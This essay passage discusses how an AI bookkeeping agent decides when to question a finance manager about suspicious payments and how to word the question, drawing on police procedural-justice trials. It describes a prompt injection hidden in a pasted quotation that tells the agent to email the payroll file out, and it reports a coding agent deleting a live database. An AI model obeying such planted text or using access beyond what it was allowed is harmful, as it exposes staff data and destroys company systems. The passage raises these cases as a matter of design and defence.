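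But nobody can foresee every permission an agent will need, because new sub-goals come up during the work. Limits also tend to loosen over time. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and they found no deployed system with a principled way to narrow it again. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave it too much access during development work. If the finance manager clicks "always allow" for the supplier, the agent might keep paying the supplier after the contract ends. Permission for five more payments of $9,800 by December would be much safer.

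### If the harm is grave

Sending ten awkward messages a year may seem worthwhile if one of them might save a life, and the formula partly supports this. If H were 30,000 times C instead of 300 times, the threshold with q at 0.17 would fall to about 1 in 5,000. An agent should therefore be willing to ask about a possible poisoning on far weaker evidence than it would need to ask about a suspicious taxi receipt.

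However, an agent that asks too freely can prevent less misconduct because people stop heeding it. Take the 100 real cases at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A selective agent raises 90 of them, and if people heed 17% of its concerns, it prevents about 15. An agent that asks about everything raises all 100, but if people then heed only 5% of its concerns, it prevents five. This difference matters more when the potential harm is greater, so an agent that wants people to take grave concerns seriously should be especially sparing with minor ones.

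The agent also has to use the probability of the grave harm itself. Suppose the chance that a farmer's fertiliser order is for a bomb is 1 in 10 million. Even if H were 300,000C, the threshold would be about 1 in 51,000, so that chance would be roughly 200 times too low. Almost any purchase could contribute to a disaster, so an agent that considered only the severity of the disaster would question everybody.

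When there is strong evidence of grave harm, asking about it may be too dangerous because the question warns the person and delays action. The agent should at least stop helping before it asks.

### What a quieter agent would miss

An agent trained to stay quiet will let some real wrongdoing continue. Suppose a developer makes the agent require stronger evidence before it flags a case, so that it flags 60% of real cases instead of 90%, and 0.1% of innocent ones instead of 1%. If 1 in 1,000 tasks involves misconduct, then over 100,000 tasks the agent will question about 900 fewer innocent people but miss 30 more cases of misconduct.

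| Agent | Guilty people questioned | Innocent people questioned | Net benefit if q is 0.17 | Net benefit if q is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks readily | 90 | 999 | 3,591C | 351C |
| Asks sparingly | 60 | 100 | 2,960C | 800C |

If people pay equal attention to both agents and q is 0.17, the agent that asks readily does more good, and the objection is correct. But if its extra questions lower q to 0.05 while q stays at 0.17 for the quieter agent, the quieter agent does about eight times as much good. Which agent is better depends mostly on how quickly people tire of concerns, which nobody has measured.

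A developer can also accidentally train an agent to raise too few concerns. If 1 task in 1,000 involves misconduct, an agent that never raises a concern is right 99.9% of the time. Training that penalises mistaken concerns but not missed misconduct will reward silence. To avoid this, the developer can plant fake frauds in test accounts and penalise the agent for each one it misses, in proportion to the harm that fraud would have done if real.

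The agent can also keep a short note of what it noticed and why it didn't ask. The company's auditor can then review a sample of these notes, since several weak signs might look serious together. But the notes would record suspicions about innocent people who had no chance to answer, so the company should restrict access to the notes and delete them after a set time.

### When nobody knows the base rate

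A company knows how much misconduct it has caught but not how much it has missed, so it can only estimate the base rate. A rough estimate is enough if it shows whether the base rate is above or below the threshold for asking. The agent in the original example is 90 times as likely to flag a guilty task as an innocent one. With H at 300C and q at 0.17, it should ask about a typical flagged case if the base rate is above about 1 in 4,600. With q at 0.05, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,350. A company that is confident the base rate is near 1 in 100, or near 1 in 100,000, doesn't need a better estimate.

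A company can learn more about how often concerns are justified by checking how past ones turned out. Suppose someone independently checks 160 concerns about suppliers at home addresses and finds no misconduct in any of them. If those cases are typical, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.9% of such concerns are justified, and the agent should raise them only when it has further evidence. One company may never see 160 such cases, but a developer could pool results from many companies if they agreed to share them.

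The checks have to be independent because replies don't reliably show who is guilty. If the agent judged by them, a good liar would count as innocent, and an honest person who never answered might count as guilty. Starting with a high guess about guilt and letting the agent test it alone would also be a mistake. Interrogators who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it, and an agent might do the same, then take the defensive replies it provoked as proof that it was right.

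### Errors that keep hitting the same people

The figure of ten mistaken concerns a year is based on the assumption that errors fall on innocent people at random, in which case only about 1 person in 400 would get more than 20 in a year. But suppose all the errors involve suppliers run by managers' relatives, and 5% of managers use such suppliers. Those managers would each get about 208 mistaken concerns a year, or four a week, and everybody else would get none, though the average false-positive rate would still be 1%.

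The formula gives the wrong answer for these managers unless the agent updates both p and C. Once a manager has shown that the board approved a relative's firm, the family connection is no longer much evidence of fraud, so p should fall. C should rise, because the fortieth mistaken question probably hurts more than the first. Even if the benefit to the company exceeded the harm, it would be unfair to make a few honest people bear nearly all of that harm.

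A company can notice when an agent repeatedly questions the same innocent person by counting mistaken concerns per person as well as per task. If an agent has wrongly questioned the same manager three times in a year, someone should find out why and correct the agent. Forbidding a fourth question would be riskier, because a dishonest manager could use up the limit with three odd but honest payments and then steal without being questioned.

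## How to word a concern

Nobody seems to have compared different ways for an AI agent to word a concern. But researchers have tested what police officers say when they stop people and how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, and some of those findings apply to the finance manager.

### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the fairness people see in how an authority treats them, as distinct from the outcome they get. For example, a driver can get a fine and still think the officer was fair. The social psychologist Tom Tyler developed the theory, building on work by Thibaut and Walker. Its main prediction is that people who feel someone in power has treated them fairly are more likely to accept the decision, even if they dislike it, and to cooperate next time (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015, *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*).

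CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a US Justice Department profile of the best-known field trial, divides procedural justice into four parts:

- Voice. People get a chance to speak. The manager can explain the payments before the agent decides what to do about the next one.
- Neutrality. The authority follows facts and rules instead of its own likes and dislikes. The agent would ask the same of anyone whose supplier shared their address.
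- Respect. The authority is polite and takes the person seriously. The agent doesn't lecture an experienced finance manager about approval limits.
- Trustworthy motives. People can see that the authority has a good reason for what it is doing. The agent explains that it needs an approval on file before it can pay.

The theory covers people dealing with someone who has power over them and represents a group they belong to. The agent represents the company but has only a little power over the manager, so the theory probably applies in a weaker form.

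### The Queensland trial

Early evidence for the theory came mostly from surveys, in which people may have rated the police as fair because they already trusted them. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports the first randomised field trial to test whether fair treatment improves people's opinions of the police.

*Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment at 60 roadblocks in Queensland, Australia, where police tested drivers for alcohol between December 2009 and June 2010. At 30 of the roadblocks, chosen at random, officers behaved as usual, giving each driver about 20 seconds of instructions on how to blow into the breathalyser.

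At the other 30 roadblocks, officers carried a card with a script that covered all four parts of procedural justice. They told drivers the stop was random, explained why they were worried about drink-driving and asked for suggestions about preventing crime. At the end they thanked the driver and mentioned something the driver had done right, such as wearing a seatbelt. Officers could use their own words, but a supervisor checked that they left nothing out.

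Drivers who heard the script thought the stop was fairer and were more satisfied with the officer. The effects were small. Satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and drivers' ratings of how far they had done what the police told them were 0.07 higher. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a typical driver who heard the script was more satisfied than about 57% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the script had no effect. According to CrimeSolutions, 17.4% of drivers who heard the script said the stop had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5% of the others. Drivers weren't asked whether their view had improved or worsened.

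Only 13% of the 21,000 questionnaires came back. Drivers who resented the longer stop may have thrown theirs away, which would make the script look better than it was. But a later analysis of the missing replies found that the results would hold even with a moderate bias of this kind.

Other research mostly agrees that fair treatment helps. *Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 30 studies from Australia, the United States and England and found that police programmes built on this kind of dialogue made the public more satisfied. *Shaping police officer mindsets and behaviors* (Canales and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, in which training in procedural justice improved the officers' views of policing and their behaviour on duty.

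The Queensland officers had a great advantage over the bookkeeping agent because they could truthfully tell every driver that the stop was random. That removes the suspicion altogether, and it may have helped more than the thanks or the request for suggestions, though the trial tested the script as a whole and can't show which part worked. The agent can't truthfully tell the manager that the choice was random, because it picked the manager out over five particular payments.

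### The failure in Scotland

MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the Queensland result in Scotland during a road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014. They sorted the country's 20 road policing units into matched pairs and randomly assigned one unit from each pair to the experimental group. At first, all the units worked as usual and gave drivers a questionnaire. Halfway through the campaign, the experimental units added key messages about fairness and a leaflet that thanked drivers and explained the campaign.

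Drivers' opinions of the stops improved between the first and second halves of the campaign in the control units, but not in the experimental units. MacQueen and Bradford concluded that the new messages had damaged drivers' satisfaction and their sense of fair treatment. Drivers' general trust in the police did not change significantly.

This is weak evidence that fair wording can backfire. Drivers returned 816 of 12,431 questionnaires, and only 176 of those came from the experimental units after the change. The two harmful effects were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The comparison also depends on an unexplained improvement in the control units. But all seven measured outcomes moved in the wrong direction, so the trial provides no evidence that the messages helped.

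One possible reason is that Scottish officers were already doing most of what the messages required. Unlike the officers in Queensland, they normally explained why they had stopped a driver, chatted, and tried to reassure anyone who looked worried. At least 80% of drivers gave positive answers to every question about the stop. Extra messages could add little, but they could make the stop longer or the officer stiffer. The Queensland researchers had suggested that a stop can be too short to feel fair, but its benefits fade if it goes on too long.

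The leaflet alone probably didn't cause the damage. In the experimental units, 89% of drivers who remembered the leaflet thought the officer was doing the right thing, compared with 60% of the 20 drivers who didn't remember it.

MacQueen and Bradford (2016), in *Where did it all go wrong?*, held group interviews with 55 officers from the experimental units. The researchers had meant the messages as flexible prompts, but the instructions became shorter and stricter as they passed down the ranks. Nine of the ten units understood that they had to follow a script, and the tenth never received one. Some officers refused to use the script, while others tried it, felt embarrassed and soon gave up. One said that thanking drivers for wearing a seatbelt could sound "robotic and patronising".

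Many of the officers also felt insulted. The government had just merged Scotland's eight police forces into one, morale was low, and managers were counting tickets instead of warnings. Experienced officers took the script to mean that someone thought they didn't know how to talk to the public. Some admitted that their mood might have affected how they spoke to drivers.

So the results of the Scottish trial may reflect the officers' resentment more than the effect of the messages, many of which drivers never heard. A developer is unlikely to have this problem, because an AI agent can use the same wording every time. But the risk of sounding robotic is at least as great for an agent as for a police officer.

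The officers' reactions may be the most useful part of the study for the finance manager's case. They were professionals who received a polite questionnaire to hand out, with little explanation of its purpose. In three units, officers assumed that management was looking for faults in their work, and one recalled thinking that "somebody's checking up on us". The neutral tone did not stop them from feeling accused, because they were left to guess the reason for the questionnaire.

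### Giving the reason first

Recordings of police stops also suggest that giving a reason matters. Rho, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct*, analysed body-camera footage of 577 stops of Black drivers in one American city. Of these, 81 escalated, meaning they ended in a search, handcuffing or arrest. The researchers looked only at the officer's first 45 words, which took about 27 seconds.

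In 38% of the stops that escalated, the officer gave no reason for the stop in those first words, compared with 15% of the others. Officers opened with an order, such as telling the driver to turn the car off, in 22% of the stops that escalated and 8% of the rest.

An officer who already plans to search a car might skip the explanation and start with orders, so the words may not cause the escalation. Rho and colleagues found that the pattern remained after they accounted for the legal grounds officers recorded. They also found that no driver in the escalated stops had refused to follow an order or answer a question during those first moments. Early resistance from drivers therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but the officers' private suspicions remain a possible cause.

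In the same study, questions that challenge the driver, such as "Whose car is this?", did not predict escalation. The estimate is imprecise, though, and a driver can feel insulted even by a stop that ends without a search, so these questions may still do harm.

In a second study, 188 Black men each listened to the officer's opening words from ten of the stops and imagined being the driver. Their expectations depended heavily on whether they heard an order and whether they heard a reason:

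| Officer's first words | Expected a search, handcuffing or arrest | Somewhat or very worried about force |
|---|---|---|
| An order and no reason | 85% | 81% |
| An order and a reason | 62% | 66% |
| Neither | 56% | 56% |
| A reason and no order | 37% | 47% |

When the officer gave a reason, the share of listeners who expected a bad outcome was about 20 percentage points lower, whether or not the officer also gave an order. The clips came from real stops, so they also differed in tone and other ways. A finance manager has far less to fear than these drivers. Still, a message that begins "Send me the approval for this supplier" leaves the manager guessing why. Beginning with the supplier's address avoids this.

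Experiments by Kyle Dobson, Andrea Dittmann and David Yeager more directly tested the effect of stating a purpose. In one, a uniformed, armed officer walked up to people sitting outside. According to slides on the National Academies website, the officer greeted the control group by saying hello, giving a name and asking, "Can I talk to you for a minute?" With the other group, the officer first added about ten words explaining that they were trying to get to know the community. The slides list trust, positive emotion, calming down quickly and disclosing more among the effects of the longer greeting.

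TxBSPI, a research institute at the University of Texas, explains that people normally wonder whether an officer who approaches them is investigating a crime, and the extra sentence dismisses this possibility. In UVA Batten School's *A simple statement that can help cops win people's trust*, the researchers warn that the sentence is not a fixed script and should express the officer's true goal.

The bookkeeping agent can copy only part of this. The officer's sentence worked because the officer was truthfully telling people that they were not under suspicion. The agent would be lying if it opened by saying that it was just getting to know the accounts. Its purpose is to find out, before it makes another payment, whether somebody authorised the earlier ones. If it says so, the manager will know why it is asking and what answer would resolve the concern. That should help, though probably less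 than hearing that there is no suspicion.

### When somebody else may be responsible

Sometimes an agent can raise a problem without suggesting that the reader caused it. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec by default gives no authority to instructions in quoted text or tool output, since these may come from someone other than the user.

Suppose a finance manager pastes a supplier's quotation into the chat and asks for a summary. One line is an instruction to email the payroll file to an outside address. The agent could reply that it found this instruction in the pasted text and hasn't followed it because it may not have come from the manager, then ask the manager to confirm if they do want the file sent. An honest manager who never noticed the line will probably be grateful, because the message treats them as the target of an attack.

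Or suppose the agent finds that the payment rules on the company's internal wiki changed last night, and payments to one supplier no longer need any approval. It could say that the page has changed and ask who can confirm the new rule, since someone may have tampered with it. If the manager made the edit dishonestly, they could then undo it and blame an intruder. The company would avoid the bad payment but might never learn who was responsible, so the agent should still keep a record of the change.

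This approach is honest only if a third party could have caused the problem. In the hidden instruction's case, that is the most likely explanation. For the five payments to the manager's home address, a hacker is a much less likely culprit, and an agent that suggested one just to be tactful would be making something up. Mentioning a third party can also cast suspicion on someone else. If the agent asks whether "someone on your team" changed the wiki, it shifts suspicion from the manager to three junior colleagues who can't answer.

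The agent can always avoid claiming more than its records show. It can tell a manager "your login approved this supplier" rather than "you approved this supplier", which would be false if a colleague had used the manager's password. The first wording also makes it easier for an honest manager to notice that someone else has been using their account.

### Holding a payment without a flat refusal

If the agent holds the sixth payment, its message is a refusal as well as a question. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared a brief denial that gave no reason with factual, diverting and opinionated denials. In one study the chatbot refused because of a technical limit, and in another because of a policy. People's perceptions differed significantly between the styles.

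In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. They found that the best way to turn down a potentially harmful request was to comply partially, giving general information without details somebody could act on. This reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The person's actual motive for the request made little difference to how they saw the response.

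Zheng and colleagues checked nine current models and found that they rarely comply partially. They also tested six reward models, which rate a model's answers during training, and found that these score partial compliance too low. A developer who wants an agent to comply partially may therefore have to train it to do so.

General information about payments wouldn't help the finance manager. The equivalent for the bookkeeping agent is to ask its question without stopping the rest of the work, and to tell the manager that the work is continuing. These studies measured reactions to refused requests rather than to suspicion, so an agent that explains its hold well may avoid annoying the manager but still hurt them.

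### Five versions of the question

These are five of the many ways the agent could question the manager about the supplier, ranging from an outright accusation to a bare statement of the records.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Accusation | You set up a fake supplier at your home address and paid it $49,000. Explain yourself. |
| Demand for reasons | Why did you send five payments of $9,800 to your own address? |
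| Short question | Five payments just under the limit went to your home address. Is there an approval on file? |
| Explained request | The sixth invoice from this supplier, for $9,800, has arrived. The supplier's address matches yours, and each of the five earlier payments ($49,000 in total) was below the $10,000 approval limit, so I need to see an approval before I pay it. I can open the ledger and the invoices but not the board's papers. Could you send me the document, or tell me who can confirm it? I'll carry on with the rest of the accounts in the meantime. |
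| Bare record | Supplier 4417: five payments, $49,000. Address matches employee record. Approval document: none found. |

The ratings below are judgements based on the research on questions and police stops, since nobody has tested these messages on real managers.

| Version | Implied accusation | Clarity | Ease of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Complete | High | Low, because the manager has to disprove a crime |
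| Demand for reasons | Strong | Fairly high | Low, because any explanation may seem inadequate |
| Short question | Moderate | Fairly high | High, but a bare "yes" proves nothing |
| Explained request | Weaker, but still present | High | High, because one document or name is enough |
| Bare record | Uncertain | Low | Low, because it doesn't ask for anything |

The accusation is clear, but the agent is stating as fact something it doesn't know. The demand for reasons is the kind of "why" question people tend to avoid asking, and it sets no limit on what the manager has to justify, so they might start by explaining how they met their spouse's first client.

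The short question is the message the agent sent in the original example. Its phrase "just under the limit" hints at a motive, and the message leaves the manager to guess whether the sixth payment will go out.

The bare record can worry a manager, even though it looks the fairest because it contains only facts. The manager can't tell whether it is a warning, a request or an entry copied to them by mistake, and may well conclude that the agent is building a file on them. The Scottish officers reacted in much this way to a questionnaire that came without a stated reason.

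The explained request is the best of the five, but it is also the longest, and a manager reading it on a phone may see only the first sentence. It doesn't hide the coincidence of the address and the limit, so most managers will still realise that the agent has considered fraud. It is less insulting mainly because it shows that the agent would accept an ordinary answer.

### What the message should contain

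The message should start with what the agent saw. Exact amounts, dates and invoice numbers let the manager check the facts and sometimes spot an error in them. The agent should leave out words that imply a motive, such as "split", "hid" or "avoided", because the ledger doesn't record motives. It should also include the fact that prompted its question. If it mentioned the limit but not the address, the manager might answer the wrong question and then get a second message, which would feel like a trap.

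The agent should also tell the manager what it can't see. This is the easiest way to show good faith, because it gives a reason for asking that has nothing to do with the manager's character. The agent has to describe these limits accurately, so if it can open the board's folder but hasn't, it should look there before it writes.

The manager needs an easy way to answer. If the agent asks for a document or the name of someone who can confirm the contract, the manager can tell when they have answered. A paper record from last March is fine if the company secretary can vouch for it. The agent should also make it easy for the manager to say that it has misread the records. An "approved" button would be quicker, but tired managers would click it without reading, and the agent would have nothing to verify.

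Finally, the agent should tell the manager what happens next, for example that it is holding one payment and will release it when it gets the approval. If the manager is likely to wonder who else can read the exchange, the agent should say that too. If the company's auditors can open the conversation, the agent can't promise that it is private, but it can truthfully say that it hasn't sent the message to anyone else. If there is a deadline, the agent should explain what happens if the manager misses it, so that a manager about to go on holiday knows whether to reply first.

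Michigan got nearly all of this wrong in its fraud questionnaire, which didn't explain to people why the software had flagged them. Many honest people could have cleared themselves if the state had told them which weeks looked wrong, admitted that the software had averaged their income, and asked for their payslips.

The agent should not add anything else. One Scottish officer argued that drivers accept a warning or a ticket, but feel kicked if they get a lecture as well. Similarly, a manager whose payment is on hold doesn't need a paragraph about why approval limits matter. Saying that the agent "is not accusing anyone" is also risky, because it may make the manager think of an accusation when they hadn't before.

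### Problems with careful wording

Gentle wording can hide a serious warning. Suppose a colleague has used the manager's login to create the supplier. The manager needs to realise quickly that something is wrong, but a message that asks for "supporting documents when convenient" could sit unread for a week. The agent should state the stakes plainly while staying gentle about the person. It can open with the $49,000 and the held payment and say nothing about the manager's honesty. If the possible harm is grave, it should name the danger directly, even though this will upset an innocent reader more. Neutral wording must not deceive, so if the manager asks whether the agent suspects fraud, it should admit that the payments look like misconduct.

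Another problem is that a manager who has seen the same explained request 20 times will skip to the end, just as the Scottish officers put away their prompt cards. Vance and colleagues' experiments with security warnings suggest that rephrasing the message each time would slow this habituation. But the agent might then write more harshly to some managers than to others, and nobody would notice unless they compared the messages. A company can test one template for fairness much more easily than a thousand improvised messages.

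A reasonable compromise is to give every message the same structure, so that only the facts of the case vary. Each message would begin with the particular supplier, amount and oddity, followed by the standard sentences about access and next steps. A manager who skims would then at least see what is different about this case. Even so, better wording can't make up for an agent asking too often.

The hardest objection is that a considerate question helps guilty people. By mentioning the board's papers, the agent tells a dishonest manager which excuse would work and that it can't check the excuse itself. The agent that asks readily questioned 999 innocent people and 90 guilty ones. Let C be the harm a question does to an innocent person, and assume again that each case of misconduct does 300C of harm. If better wording halves the harm to innocent people, it prevents about 500C of harm. But each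 percentage point by which it lowers the chance that a guilty person heeds the question adds 270C. The whole gain would disappear if that chance fell from 17% to about 15%.

The wording may give away less than it seems to. A finance manager already knows that a board approval would excuse the payments. The manager can't rely on that excuse if the agent asks the company secretary to confirm it, because the secretary can't confirm an approval that never existed. The agent should contact the secretary using details it already has, since a dishonest manager could supply an email address they control. A junior employee might learn more from the agent's hints, so the agent should be more careful about describing gaps in its access to readers who probably don't know about them.

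The agent can reduce the risk further by asking for a kind of evidence without suggesting the answer. "Who authorised this contract?" leaves the manager to name the board, whereas "Did the board approve this in March?" lets them just agree. The open question is also safer for honest people. Respondents in Swann and colleagues' research nearly always accepted the premise of a leading question, and a busy manager might agree to "March" when the board met in April. An auditor who later found the April minutes could mistake that careless "yes" for a lie.
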